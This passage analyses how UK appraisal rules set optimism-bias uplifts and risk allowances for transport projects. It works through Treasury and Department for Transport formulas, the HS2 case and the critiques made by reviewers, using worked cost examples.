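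Uplifts fall as a design matures because the project team adds what it learns to the estimate. At the strategic outline stage, a road may be little more than a line on a map. By the full business case, engineers have usually fixed the route, investigated the ground and designed the junctions. Planning permission, which may have been doubtful at the start, is in place or close to it.

A lower uplift does not in itself reduce a project's cost. Suppose a road has a base estimate of £100 million at the strategic outline stage, and a 46% uplift gives a forecast of £146 million. If that forecast is right, the base estimate should have risen to about £122 million by the full business case, when a 20% uplift again gives £146 million. If the base estimate is still £100 million, the forecast drops to £120 million. The road may have avoided the problems that affected other projects, or the team may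 not have found them yet.

For a typical project, though, the 2020 figures do not improve. The P50 stays at 18% for roads and 19% for rail, and only the worst outcomes become less extreme. Oxford Global Projects offered three explanations. Many risks arise during construction, so planning does not resolve them. Planners also tend to stick close to their first estimate, as people in risk workshops do. And major scope changes affect only a minority of projects, so they lengthen the tail of the distribution without moving the median. On this account, the high early uplift for a road mostly covers the chance that it will be one of the few whose scope changes drastically.

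The explanations are plausible, but the early-stage figures seem to rest on less evidence than the number of projects suggests. The study gives P80 uplifts for 12 groups of British or worldwide projects. In 11 of them, including tunnels, trains and computer systems, the P80 is 61 or 62 percentage points higher at the strategic outline stage than at the full business case. This pattern would be very unlikely if each group had been measured separately, which suggests that the consultants estimated one general effect of stage and added it to almost every group. If so, the 46% for British roads is not an average of 202 roads measured from their earliest estimates, and the unchanging P50 is a single finding repeated many times.

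The department asked a group of academics to check the study. In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) judged the analysis rigorous and its recommendations plausible, but could not rerun it because the data were confidential. They noticed that some road figures for the strategic outline and outline stages were identical to 13 decimal places. They also thought the constant P50 might need more investigation, because the median overrun in their own earlier data on British rail projects was 40% from the first planning stage and 60% from the second.

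Their objection matters less for the mean uplifts, which do fall from stage to stage. The 46% for roads at the strategic outline stage is also close to the 44% that Mott MacDonald got from three roads. This agreement makes both figures somewhat more credible, but the evidence for each is weak and neither is precise.

Once construction starts, the uplift should keep falling. Because there was no data on how fast, Flyvbjerg suggested reducing it in proportion to spending. When a client has spent 40% of the budget, 60% of the uplift remains, so a 15% road uplift becomes 9%. This rule prevents an optimistic team from arguing for a faster reduction, but it does not account for when the risks occur. A tunnel through bad ground, for example, may carry most of its risk in the first few months.

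### Choosing the comparison

The choice of reference class can change an uplift more than any later step. A broad class gives more data but may include projects that have little in common with the new one. Projects in a narrow class are more similar to it, but a few unusual ones can dominate the class.

The uplift depends on which past projects are used for comparison, as British bridges and tunnels show. At the full business case, the six British examples in the 2020 study had a mean overrun of 60%, while the worldwide group of 117 had 28%. A new bridge with a base estimate of £100 million would therefore need £160 million based on the British group or £128 million based on the worldwide one. Statistical tests found no significant difference between British and foreign projects, but with only six British examples, they could easily miss a real one. Oxford Global Projects recommended the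 worldwide group for bridges, tunnels and rail. This is reasonable, but it relies on a lack of evidence for a difference, which does not show that British and foreign projects have similar overruns.

There were enough British roads to calculate an uplift from them alone. Three of four tests found a significant difference in cost overruns between British and foreign roads. At the full business case, the worldwide P80 uplift was 47% and the British one 37%, so using the worldwide figure would have added £10 million to the example road's budget.

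In 2004, Flyvbjerg thought at least ten projects were normally enough for a reference class. The 2020 study considers fewer than 20 too small. Either number may be enough for a rough average, but a high percentile needs more. For a random sample of n projects, the share that falls below the true P80 has a standard error, a measure of how far it typically strays from 80%, of:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n)

The standard error of an estimated P80's percentile rank is about nine percentage points with 20 projects and just under three with 202. With 20 projects, a figure labelled P80 could easily be the true P70 or P90. Estimates further into the tail are less reliable because they depend on very few projects. In the 2004 sample of 34 bridges and tunnels, only three or four projects had overruns above the 83% used as the P90 uplift.

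As the rail sample grew from 46 projects in 2004 to 355, the P50 uplift fell from 40% to 19%, while the P80 barely moved, from 57% to 60%. For an even chance of staying within budget, the £300 million metro would need £357 million on the later figures, down from £420 million. Some of the change may reflect real differences between countries, because the larger sample includes Asian and other railways missing from the first. Even so, the 2004 P50 was much less certain than its two digits implied.

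When a project belongs to more than one class, the 2004 guidance applies a separate uplift to each part. For a £100 million scheme consisting of £70 million of road and £30 million of bridge, the P80 uplifts are £22.4 million for the road and £16.5 million for the bridge, or £38.9 million in total. Like other sums of percentiles, this total is probably more than the scheme needs for an 80% chance of staying within budget.

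Project size matters as well. The department supplied records of 5,294 finished projects from Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railways, but their median cost was only £650,000 and most were maintenance or improvement work. Oxford Global Projects kept them out of its rail class and advised using its rail uplifts only for projects with a base cost above £7 million. De Reyck and colleagues pointed out that about 90% of Network Rail's projects are below that threshold. They wanted clearer advice on which projects the uplifts suit, since an uplift based on new railways is little help in estimating the cost of repairing a platform.

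### Long tails

Most projects overrun moderately or not at all, but a few have very large overruns. In the worldwide group of IT projects, the P50 uplift at the full business case is zero, but the mean is 42%. For buildings, the P50 is 13% and the mean is 44%.

Oxford Global Projects discarded the lowest and highest 5% of overruns in each group before calculating these means, because it thought the worst cases would otherwise push the uplifts too high. For the ten invented roads, dropping just the best and the worst lowers the mean from 23% to 18%. De Reyck and colleagues objected that extreme overruns are a real part of what projects cost. They asked for figures showing how much difference the trimming made, and suggested removing only values extreme enough to be possible data errors.

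If the purpose of an uplift is to correct bias, the mean should include the worst 5% of overruns. A government has to pay for those projects too, so a mean that leaves them out will probably be too low for the whole programme. Trimming them does make the uplift more stable, which is useful in a small class where one project could change it by several percentage points. It is harder to justify for the 977 roads, where it removes about 49 of the worst overruns from the average.

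The reviewers also disagreed with the advice on contingency. Oxford Global Projects suggested the P50, P65 and P80 as low, middle and high figures, and kept the mean for economic appraisal. De Reyck and colleagues would use the mean for contingency too, because a large set of projects budgeted at the P50 will usually run short of money overall. They accepted the P80 as a useful guide to a cost that a single project is unlikely to exceed.

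A more basic gap is that nobody had tested the British uplifts against later projects. The reviewers recommended calculating uplifts from one part of the data and checking them on the rest, and comparing forecasts made since 2004 with the projects' actual costs. Bayram and Al-Jibouri, whose work the Department for Transport's study cites, ran the first kind of test on 420 Turkish building projects, calculating uplifts from three quarters of them and applying those uplifts to the remaining quarter. The uplifts generally made the forecasts more accurate, although how much depended on how the researchers measured error. This result is encouraging for the method, but it does not show that 20% is the right uplift for a British road.

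Changes of scope account for many of the largest overruns. A risk allowance under the department's rules excludes a major change to a road's purpose, but an uplift includes it, because the final costs in the data include whatever clients added along the way. The uplift on a two-lane road therefore has to cover some of the risk that ministers will later decide to build four lanes. De Reyck and colleagues suggested sending any project with a significant change of scope back to the first approval stage for a new base estimate. If departments did this consistently, fewer extreme overruns would enter the records, and the uplifts could be smaller and more reliable.

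## The Treasury view: begin with an uplift and reduce it as risks are dealt with

Under HM Treasury's February 2026 rules, appraisers add the uplift before anyone has studied the project's own risks in detail. As the work goes on, they estimate specific risks and look for ways to prevent, reduce, transfer or avoid them. They then cut the uplift "in proportion to the level of risk prevented".

On this view, the uplift stands in for risks that the team doesn't yet know about. Reducing it as risks are dealt with makes sense only if it represents risks as well as optimism, and the team can find and deal with some of those risks. Optimism is a tendency, which a project team cannot remove one piece at a time.

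The rules distinguish the cost of a risk from the cost of preventing it. If a new road might flood, the closure and the repairs are costs of the risk, and larger drains are a prevention cost. Prevention costs join the core cost of the project, and a measure is worth including only if it costs less than the risk it prevents. Contingency covers what is left:

Contingency = (original uplift − risks prevented) + value of risks not prevented

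This sum appears in the financial case, although the project itself does not normally receive the money.

### The official example

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) applies the formula to Option Spruce, an imaginary £100 million infrastructure project. It counts as non-standard civil engineering, so the uplift starts at 66%, roughly the average overrun Mott MacDonald found on such projects. The appraisers then identify one risk, which would add £30 million if it happened. They change the design to prevent it completely, at a cost of £10 million, and take £30 million off the uplift.

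| | At the start | After prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Investment cost | £100 million | £110 million |
| Uplift | £66 million | £36 million |
| Identified risks not prevented | none | none |
| Total | £166 million | £146 million |

With no other identified risks, the contingency is the remaining £36 million. The total falls by £20 million, which is the £30 million risk less the £10 million spent on preventing it.

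HM Treasury places the £110 million in the economic case and the £36 million in the financial case, so it is unclear whether the economic case should include the £36 million as well. It probably should, because the 2026 rules require appraisers to adjust costs for optimism when they test value for money, and HM Treasury's older guidance on optimism bias defines the best estimate of a proposal's economic cost as one that includes an allowance for risk and optimism. Including it could change the result. If Spruce's benefits were worth £130 million, the project would pass at a cost of £110 million but fail at £146 million.

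### The missing probability

The example gives the risk a cost but no probability. Subtracting the whole £30 million is correct only if the risk was certain to happen. The uplift is an average over many past projects, and a £30 million problem that occurred in 40% of them would have added only £12 million to the average. Preventing it should therefore reduce the uplift by £12 million to £54 million, making the total £164 million instead of £146 million.

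The probability also determines whether the £10 million is well spent. Suppose past projects faced the same risk as Spruce, at the same odds:

| Probability of the risk | Expected value | Uplift left after prevention | Total, including the £10 million | Change from £166 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £6 million | £60 million | £170 million | +£4 million |
| 40% | £12 million | £54 million | £164 million | −£2 million |
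| 70% | £21 million | £45 million | £155 million | −£11 million |
| 100% | £30 million | £36 million | £146 million | −£20 million |

Judged by expected value, prevention saves money only if the risk has more than a one-in-three chance of happening. Under the official subtraction, it appears to save £20 million whatever the probability. A team could therefore spend £10 million to prevent a risk with an expected cost of £6 million and report a £20 million saving.

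HM Treasury describes its examples as illustrative and may have left out the probability to keep the arithmetic short. The "level of risk" in the rules can easily mean probability multiplied by cost, and the earlier 2018 edition of the Green Book was explicit about this. *Contingency provision*, an entry in the online construction reference work Designing Buildings, quotes that edition as counting measured risks "on an expected likelihood basis". Appraisers who follow the rules rather than copying the example should use expected values.

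The older guidance, which reduces the uplift cause by cause, provides another check on the £30 million cut (45% of the original uplift). In that guidance, HM Treasury attributes 9% of the overrun on non-standard civil engineering to poor project intelligence, such as too little ground investigation, and 5% to site characteristics. A team that dealt fully with both would take about £9 million off Spruce's uplift. To take off £29 million, it would have to deal fully with poor project intelligence and with the largest cause, an inadequate business case (35%), so preventing one risk would rarely justify a cut of that size.

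Subtracting full costs also puts no lower limit on the uplift. If Spruce's team prevented three risks of £30 million each, the formula would give an uplift of minus £24 million. With the older method, the uplift cannot fall below zero, because the shares of all the causes add up to 100%.

### A risk that the team identifies but does not prevent

Most risk registers contain risks that nobody can prevent at a reasonable price. The official example has none, so it never uses the second half of the formula. Suppose Spruce's team finds the £30 million risk, gives it a 40% probability and accepts it. The uplift stays at £66 million because the team has prevented nothing. The formula then adds the remaining risk, which is £12 million at its expected value, or £30 million if the team uses the full cost, as in the example. The total rises to £178 million or £196 million.

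If past projects faced similar risks, this counts the risk twice, because the overruns behind the 66% already include it. To avoid this, the team would move £12 million from the uplift to the risk allowance, leaving £54 million of uplift and a total of £166 million. The client would know more about where the money might go, but finding the risk would not change the project's likely cost.

| What the team does | Formula with the full £30 million | Formula with the expected £12 million | Expected value, without double counting |
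|---|---|---|---|
| Does not identify the risk | £166 million | £166 million | £166 million |
| Identifies it but does not prevent it | £196 million | £178 million | £166 million |
| Prevents it for £10 million | £146 million | £164 million | £164 million |

In the first two columns, a team that reports a risk it can't prevent has a higher total than a team that never looked for one, so a promoter who wants approval would do better to leave the risk out of the register. In the last column, reporting the risk carries no penalty.

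Mitigation that only partly works causes the same problem. If a measure halves the probability from 40% to 20%, the team has prevented £6 million of risk and still carries £6 million. The formula gives a contingency of £60 million plus £6 million, while the version without double counting gives £54 million plus £6 million.

The previous edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2022), avoided this by letting appraisers reduce the uplift as they included estimated risk costs, whether or not they prevented the risks. The 2026 wording allows a reduction only when risks are prevented. This helpfully stops a team from lowering the uplift just by writing a longer risk register, but it does so by keeping money in the uplift for risks that also appear in the allowance.

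Adding a risk on top of the full uplift is correct if past projects did not face anything like it. For example, Spruce might cross a site with an unusual kind of contamination. Preventing that risk should not reduce the uplift, because the 66% never covered it. The team would spend £10 million on prevention and keep the full £66 million uplift, for a total of £176 million. Appraisers therefore need to check whether past overruns included risks of this kind before using either half of the formula, a step missing from the official example.

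### Why let the uplift fall at all

A fixed uplift would penalise good management. If Spruce's uplift stayed at £66 million whatever the team did, spending £10 million to prevent a likely £30 million problem would raise the forecast from £166 million to £176 million, even though the project had become safer. Letting the uplift fall gives managers credit for this work, which matters most early on, when design changes are still cheap.

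The approach can also give decision-makers one total to follow from the first rough estimate to the final approval. Suppose a survey shows that Spruce needs £8 million of drainage that the first estimate left out, which raises the base estimate to £108 million. If the uplift was there partly to cover forgotten work, it can fall to £58 million, and the total stays at £166 million. A minister who approved that total would not have to approve an increase each time the engineers learned something. The UK Government's *Guidance on Developing Business Cases* mentions better data as well as mitigation as reasons to reduce the uplift. The contingency formula, however, subtracts only the risks a team has prevented, so on a strict reading the drainage would raise the total to £174 million.

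The size of the remaining uplift can also affect approval. Under its older guidance, HM Treasury accepts a high uplift in a strategic outline case but not normally in a full business case. If it is still high by then, officials should withhold approval or attach conditions, such as further research and costing. This gives a team a strong reason both to investigate its risks before asking for money and to claim that it has dealt with them.

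### The evidence for a reduction

In its older guidance, HM Treasury requires "clear and tangible evidence" that the team has dealt with the causes of past overruns before anyone reduces the uplift, and says that someone independent should verify this evidence. One way to do this is a Gateway Review, in which people from outside the project examine it at set decision points. The 2026 passage on reducing the uplift doesn't repeat the requirement, but it refers organisations without their own data to the older guidance.

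The reasons for the specialist hospital's mitigation factors illustrate what counts as evidence. The client takes full credit for site conditions because it has owned the land for at least 20 years and investigated it thoroughly within the last five. It takes full credit for design complexity because the design has worked on a similar project and the client has hired key members of the team responsible. It takes only 40% credit for the business case because the case still lacks detail.

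A reviewer can check facts like these fairly easily, but it is harder to judge how much each one should reduce the uplift. On Spruce, an inadequate business case accounts for 35% of the £66 million uplift, or about £23 million. Raising the credit from 40% to 70% would cut the uplift by a further £7 million. A reviewer would have little basis for choosing between the two percentages, because HM Treasury provides no data on how much less a project overruns when its business case is 70% adequate.

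As with the hospital's choice of contractors, some earlier teams may have taken the same precaution. Suppose half of them had prevented the £30 million risk, and it occurred on 40% of the other projects. It would then have added only £6 million to the average overrun, so preventing it on Spruce should leave £60 million of uplift, not £54 million. A team should get credit only for doing more than its predecessors usually did, and reviewers cannot establish that from one project.

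### How HS2 reduced its uplift

High Speed Two, or HS2, was a plan for a railway from London to the West Midlands and on to Manchester and Leeds. HS2 Ltd's *HS2 Cost and Risk Model Report* (2012) sets out how the state-owned company in charge reduced the uplift for the first phase. HS2 Ltd started at 66% and went through the causes in the Treasury's table, deciding how much of each still applied. Its scores added up to 52 out of 100, which gave an uplift of 52% of 66%, or 34.3%. These were some of its judgements:

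| Cause of past overruns | Share in the table | Share HS2 Ltd kept | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate business case | 35 | 10 | Wide consultation, and spare capacity in the design |
| Degree of innovation | 9 | 0 | Railways abroad already used the technology |
| Technology | 8 | 2 | Cautious choices, and some risks already in the risk assessment |
| Environmental impact | 5 | 2 | Changes to the route, and contamination already in the risk assessment |
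| Poor project intelligence | 9 | 9 | Ground surveys only due to begin in 2012 |

The business case score alone reduced the uplift by 16.5 percentage points. HS2 Ltd argued that the stations and track could handle more trains than the opening timetable needed, and that consultation had already led to many route changes, so later changes were less likely.

Some of the other cuts did not depend on preventing a risk. HS2 Ltd lowered the share for contamination partly because its quantified risk assessment already included a sum for it. That reason fits the 2022 Green Book, under which the uplift falls as priced risks enter the estimate, but it would not justify a cut under a strict reading of the 2026 wording.

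The smaller uplift reduced the total only slightly, because a separate risk allowance replaced most of the amount removed. The first phase had an estimated cost of £9.9 billion before any provision for risk. HS2 Ltd added £2.2 billion for assessed risks and £4.2 billion for the remaining uplift, a combined £6.4 billion, or 64% of the base cost. The full 66% uplift, with no separate risk allowance, would have added £6.5 billion.

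Moran and Shreedhar (2024) argue in *HS2 reveals the pervasiveness of optimism bias in government decision making* that the HS2 method lets optimism return "through the back door". The people who underestimate a project's cost also judge how well they have reduced its risks, and they are likely to be too optimistic about both. Moran and Shreedhar propose no longer reducing uplifts after teams identify risks, and raising the uplift percentages. They would also narrow the gap between the upper and lower bounds to ten percentage points, so that officials have less room to choose a convenient figure.

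Their main evidence is that the estimate for HS2's main civil engineering works rose 85%, from about £5.8 billion to £10.7 billion, by 2020. If the first figure contained no allowance for risk, even the full 66% uplift would have been too small. The reduction can't explain the whole shortfall, and the case supports higher uplifts for very large projects more clearly than it supports a ban on reducing uplifts.

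The later history is more damaging to the particular judgements HS2 Ltd made. In its response to an independent review of the project, the UK Government lists changing objectives and political priorities among the causes of HS2's problems, along with main construction contracts awarded before the design was mature enough. It also says the level of costs and risk was "very badly underestimated". In the Treasury's table, unclear or changing requirements come under "inadequate business case", the cause for which HS2 Ltd had claimed the largest reduction in the uplift. The table attributes none of the capital cost overruns on non-standard civil engineering to politics, so HS2 Ltd had no uplift to keep or remove under that heading.

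According to the Department for Transport, HS2 later replaced percentage uplifts with extensive risk assessments that drew on detailed registers and the final costs of other work. UK Government advice on the cost of cancelling HS2 has since applied the full 66% uplift to an early and very uncertain estimate, which includes making good unfinished structures.

Ending reductions, as Moran and Shreedhar propose, would remove the opportunity for abuse but bring back the penalty for prevention and count priced risks twice. If HS2 Ltd had kept the full 66% and applied it to the base cost plus the assessed risks, as it appears to have done with the lower percentage, its total provision would have been about £10.2 billion instead of £6.4 billion. That might have been closer to the eventual cost, but only because one error offset another. A narrower change would deal with most of the objection. Teams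 could subtract no more than the expected value of a risk, and only where past projects had faced the same risk, and someone outside the project would set the amount.

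## Adding the two or choosing between them: British transport rules before and after 2021

The Treasury's rules set out how to reduce an uplift, but a team also has to know which cost to apply it to. From 2006, the Department for Transport told promoters, the bodies that propose transport projects, to add the expected value of the risks to the base estimate and then uplift the sum. Since July 2021, it has told them to uplift the base estimate alone. The risk assessment now produces a separate estimate, and the promoter reports only one of the two estimates when testing value for money.

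### Pricing the risks, then raising the total

The older calculation comes from the Department for Transport's *The Estimation and Treatment of Scheme Costs* (2006):

Reported cost = (base estimate + expected value of risks) × (1 + uplift)

In the example, a local road would cost £26 million to build before any provision for risk. The risk assessment adds £1.25 million, which makes £27.25 million. A 15% uplift on that sum adds £4.09 million, for a total of £31.34 million.

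Promoters had to price every identifiable risk that was likely to matter, even if its probability or cost was very uncertain. The Strategic Rail Authority, a public body that then oversaw the railways, had suggested adding a percentage for "contingency" to the priced risks. The department stopped accepting this addition, which left the uplift as the only general provision.

The department expected the risk-adjusted estimate to rise and the uplift to fall as a design matured. For roads, the uplift was 44% at the first approval stage, 15% at the second and 3% at the third. At final approval, a road's estimate therefore relied almost entirely on the project team's own risk assessment.

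### Two estimates, one reported

In 2021 the Department for Transport adopted the uplifts that Oxford Global Projects had calculated, and changed the cost to which promoters apply them. Its current method is easiest to see in a worked example from May 2024, a local road at the outline business case. The base estimate is £24.60 million, including about £1 million because construction prices should rise faster than general inflation. The expected value of the risks is £4.50 million, and the uplift is 23%. The first two rows below are the department's estimates, and the other two apply the 2006 formula to the same road:

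| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-adjusted estimate | 24.60 + 4.50 | £29.10 million |
| Uplifted estimate | 24.60 × 1.23 | about £30.25 million |
| 2006 formula with the new 23% uplift | (24.60 + 4.50) × 1.23 | about £35.8 million |
| 2006 formula with its own 15% uplift | (24.60 + 4.50) × 1.15 | about £33.5 million |

With the same 23% uplift, the old formula gives about £5.5 million more than the new one. In practice the change was smaller, because the department raised the percentage for this stage when it stopped applying the uplift to the risks. The 2006 formula with the 2006 percentage gives about £3.2 million more than the current rule.

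The old formula doesn't always produce a much larger provision than the new rule. In the 2006 example, the priced risks were only 5% of the base estimate, and the old formula's total was 20.5% above the base, slightly less than the 23% the new rule adds. The risks in the 2024 example are larger, at 18% of the base. Both roads are imaginary, but they show that the two rules differ most when a team has found a lot of risk.

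The difference can affect whether a project looks worthwhile. In another of the department's examples, a road has a base estimate of £95 million and benefits of £200 million. A 23% uplift raises the cost to £117 million, so the benefits are 1.7 times the cost. The road would move to a lower value-for-money band if this ratio fell below 1.5. If its risks were also 18% of the base, the old formula with a 23% uplift would give a cost of about £138 million and a ratio of 1.45. With the 15% uplift of 2006, the ratio would be 1.55, and the road would just stay in its band.

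Neither estimate fully allows for optimism about inflation. A promoter who uses a project-specific inflation forecast adds a further 4.3%, because earlier British forecasts were too low on average. This brings the uplifted estimate for the £24.60 million road to £31.55 million. The department also expects teams to price the risk of unexpected inflation in the risk register, so a promoter who reports the risk-adjusted estimate should check what the register already contains before adding the 4.3%.

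### The case for each rule

The best argument for adding an uplift to a risk allowance is that people who underestimate a road's base cost will probably underestimate its risks too. Transport Scotland's *STAG Technical Database Section 13 Risk and Uncertainty* (2014) gives this as the reason for applying the uplift to both the base cost and the risk allowance. If a team tends to price everything too low, correcting the cost of the earthworks but not the allowance for bad ground would leave part of the error in place.

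However, this argument explains only about £1 million of the extra £5.5 million, which is the 23% uplift on the risk allowance. The other £4.5 million is the allowance itself. Optimism in the risk assessment is a reason to raise the allowance from £4.5 million to £5.5 million, but it doesn't show that either sum should be added to a base estimate that already includes a full uplift.

Whether to add a risk allowance to the uplift depends on what the past overruns were measured against. If the earlier estimates already included money for identified risks, the overruns are the costs those allowances failed to cover, and a new project needs both. Flyvbjerg did not know how much contingency the budgets in his 2004 data contained, so the 2006 rule may have been right for some of them. Oxford Global Projects measured overruns from base costs without any risk provision. Its 23% therefore already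 includes the cost of bad ground and late cable diversions on past roads, which is the best argument for choosing one estimate instead of adding the two. The department changed the formula and the data together, and the new formula matches how the new overruns were measured.

The Department for Transport still accepts the concern about biased risk assessments, but now addresses it by relying on the uplift from past projects. An uplifted estimate of £30.25 million stays the same whether the team prices its risks at £4.5 million or £1 million.

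That independence also brings back the penalty for prevention that comes with a fixed uplift. Suppose the team spends £1 million on ground surveys and design changes that remove £3 million of expected risk. The base rises to £25.6 million and the risk allowance falls to £1.5 million:

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-adjusted estimate | £29.1 million | £27.1 million |
| Uplifted estimate | £30.3 million | £31.5 million |
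| 2006 formula with a 23% uplift | £35.8 million | £33.3 million |

The road's expected cost has fallen by about £2 million, but the uplifted estimate is £1.2 million higher. The department accepts a lower uplift if the promoter has good evidence, but generally not below the figure for the next stage, which is 20% for roads. Even at 20%, the estimate for this road would be £30.7 million, which is higher than it was before the team did the work.

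The 2006 formula rewards teams for preventing risks but, like the Treasury's, also rewards them for leaving risks out of the register. At a 15% uplift, omitting a £1 million risk lowers the reported cost by £1.15 million. Under the current rule, a team that reports the uplifted estimate gains nothing by hiding a risk.

### What a gap between the estimates means

The promoter reports only one estimate, but the Department for Transport advises calculating both, because a large gap between them may mean the team has misunderstood its risks.

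The risk-adjusted and uplifted estimates can be compared only if they cover the same costs. Risk assessments usually include the cost of operating and maintaining a road, while the department's uplifts apply only to building it. The £26 million road from 2006 also has £18 million of operating costs, and its full risk-adjusted estimate is £45.71 million. Applying today's 23% uplift to the construction cost alone gives about £32 million, which makes the road look far riskier than average. Adding the £18 million of operating costs brings the uplifted estimate to about £50 million, which is higher than the risk-adjusted estimate.

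The department expects the uplifted estimate to be higher in most cases, because past overruns include the cost of surprises that nobody had listed. In the 2024 example the gap is £1.15 million. The department assumes the road has no distinctive risks, attributes the gap to unlisted surprises, and reports £30.25 million.

That explanation is reasonable for a gap of this size, but it would fit almost any gap in the same direction. The uplifted estimate will also be higher if the team forgot a major risk, gave its risks unrealistically low probabilities, or has a road project that really is less risky than most. A reviewer would have to examine the risk register to tell these apart. Matching estimates are weak evidence too, since a team that knows the uplift in advance could adjust its probabilities until the totals agree.

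It is more unusual for the risk-adjusted estimate to be above the uplifted one, and the department takes this as a sign that the project may be riskier than the past projects behind the standard uplift. Suppose the £24.60 million road crossed old mine workings and its expected risks came to £8 million. The risk-adjusted estimate would be £32.6 million, which is £2.35 million above the uplifted one. The promoter could then use a higher point on the distribution of past overruns, such as the P75 uplift, which is 44% for roads at this stage and would give about £35.4 million. The promoter could also build a new reference class from roads with similar ground, if there are enough of them.

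Both responses use the risk assessment to choose the uplift without adding the two sums. This makes the uplift depend more on the team's judgement, but a promoter who wants approval has little reason to exaggerate the risks.

### Which estimate to report at each stage

The Department for Transport considers past projects the more reliable guide early on, while the risk assessment may be more informative later. It doesn't set a date for switching from one to the other. A promoter may report either estimate at any stage, but has to justify any remaining gap between the two. The department expects most promoters to report the uplifted estimate.

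The table applies each rule's percentages to the 2024 road. It keeps the base and the risks constant to isolate the effect of the uplifts, though on a real road both would change as the design developed.

| Business case | Risk-adjusted estimate | Current uplift on the base alone | 2006 uplift on base plus risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic outline | £29.1 million | £35.9 million | £41.9 million |
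| Outline | £29.1 million | £30.3 million | £33.5 million |
| Full | £29.1 million | £29.5 million | £30.0 million |

By the full business case, the choice hardly matters for this road, but it would if the team had done a poor risk assessment. With only £1 million of priced risks, the 2006 formula would give £26.4 million, £3.1 million less than the current uplifted estimate. Adding the two is therefore not always the more cautious method. Late in a project, the old formula depended heavily on a complete risk register, because a 3% uplift could cover very little of what was missing.

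The current rule has a similar weakness if the promoter reports the risk-adjusted estimate, which contains no uplift even though the department still sees a need for one late in a project. The uplifted estimate is the safer default unless the team can show that its earlier risk assessments were accurate.

The choice applies to the economic case. For the budget in the financial case, the department prefers figures from the risk assessment. The same road can therefore have a reported cost of £30.25 million when officials judge its value for money, while its budget is based on the £29.10 million estimate.

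### When a promoter can still add them

A promoter with good records of its own may replace the standard uplift with a bespoke one. The Department for Transport lets the promoter apply the bespoke uplift either to the base estimate or to the base estimate plus the priced risks, because it may cover different risks from the standard one. The promoter needs robust evidence, which could include a large database of similar projects and independent checks on its estimates. The department cites the project controls at Highways England, which then ran England's main roads, as a case where this worked.

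Suppose a road agency has compared the final costs of its finished roads with their risk-adjusted estimates and found an average overrun of 6%. The correct estimate for the 2024 road is then £29.10 million × 1.06, or about £30.8 million. The 6% measures only what the agency's risk assessments missed, so it has to be applied to the estimate that already includes the priced risks. Applying it to the base alone would give £26.1 million and leave those risks out.

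If the agency had instead measured overruns from its base estimates, the uplift should be applied to the base. The department's guidance allows either position but doesn't state this test, so a reviewer should ask which earlier estimate the agency used. Otherwise, a promoter could choose whichever position made its project look cheaper.

### Where each rule applies now

The 2021 rule very probably still applies, although the Department for Transport has replaced the May 2024 edition. The department's *Forthcoming change* (2024) scheduled an update for May 2025 that would move the standard price year from 2010 to 2023 and revise the worked examples to match. It described the change as purely presentational. The department's *Forthcoming change* (2026), which adapts transport appraisal to the new Green Book, amends the guidance on cost-benefit analysis and a table of discount rates but not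 the guidance on project costs. Neither notice announces a return to adding the risk allowance and the uplift together.

Scotland appears to have kept the older rule. Guidance from Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, was still online in September 2026. It applies the uplift to the base plus the expected risks and uses the 2006 percentages for roads. Under these rules, the 2024 road would be reported as costing £33.5 million at the outline business case in Scotland and £30.25 million in England. The Scottish road would look more expensive even if the designs, prices and risks were identical.

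Scottish rail projects mix the two approaches, using percentages that the Department for Transport recommended before 2021. In the first two stages, the promoter adds 64% to the base estimate and doesn't include a risk assessment. From the third stage, the promoter adds the expected cost of risks to the base estimate and applies a smaller uplift to the total. This uplift starts at 18%, then falls to 9% and finally 4%. A railway with a base estimate of £100 million would start at £164 million. If its team later priced the risks at £20 million, the third-stage figure would be £120 million × 1.18, or £141.6 million. With this method, the team doesn't have to rely on a risk register before it knows enough to write one, but by the last stage only 4% is left for anything the register has missed.

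### The 2026 review

In May 2026 a panel examined whether transport appraisal compares projects fairly. The Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026) judges the methods for estimating benefits favourably but finds that costs receive too little attention in practice. The panel had heard of cost estimates based on extremely outdated information. It wanted estimators to use evidence from recent projects and to examine what could make each new project expensive, such as its geology, the permissions it needs and the likely causes of delay.

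The panel took no position on whether to add the two allowances or choose between them, but it considered optimism-bias estimates "of little value" unless they accurately distinguish between projects. This objection applies more strongly to the 2021 rule than to the 2006 one. Suppose two roads each have a base estimate of £24.60 million, one on well-understood ground with £4.5 million of expected risk and the other across the mine workings with £8 million. The standard uplift gives both the same cost, £30.25 million. The 2006 formula with a 23% uplift gives £35.8 million and £40.1 million. Both totals are probably too high, but they show which road is riskier.

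A uniform uplift corrects the average error and allows a fairer comparison between roads and railways, which overrun by different amounts, so "of little value" still goes too far. But the uplift can't help officials choose between two roads at the same stage, because it raises both costs by the same proportion.

The same problem affects choices between designs for a single road. The panel wanted promoters to estimate the cost of alternatives early, when they can still trade speed or capacity against cost, but it had heard that promoters rarely take more than one option to detailed appraisal. A uniform uplift would favour the option with the lowest base estimate, even if that option carried much more risk. Promoters therefore also need risk-adjusted estimates for each design they compare, including those they later reject.

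The panel also recommended more studies of finished projects, covering where costs went wrong and where estimates had been systematically optimistic. To improve the uplifts, these studies would need to record the base estimate and the risk allowance separately at each approval. Analysts could then measure the overrun against either the base alone or the base plus the risk allowance, and a promoter would know which of the two to apply the resulting percentage to.

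## The single-allowance view: one sum that covers both

The Department for Transport asks promoters to calculate two estimates and report one. Some forecasters think a single allowance should cover both risk and optimism bias, although they disagree about how to calculate it. Bent Flyvbjerg, whose data produced Britain's first transport uplifts, would base the whole allowance on the record of past projects and add nothing for the risks in the project's risk register. Many cost engineers would instead include the tendency to underestimate in contingency, as another priced risk, and add no separate uplift.

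### Why past projects might be enough

In *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, which concerns a Canadian hydro-electric scheme, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019) argue that the root cause of overruns is that planners allow too little for problems they know can occur, such as bad ground and design changes. Managers usually blame overruns on these problems or on the weather, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier accept that such events add to costs.

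If optimism makes a base estimate too low, a risk workshop is likely to repeat the mistake, because the same people supply its probabilities. Flyvbjerg therefore prefers an uplift measured from past base estimates, which covers the risks in a register, unlisted risks and optimism.

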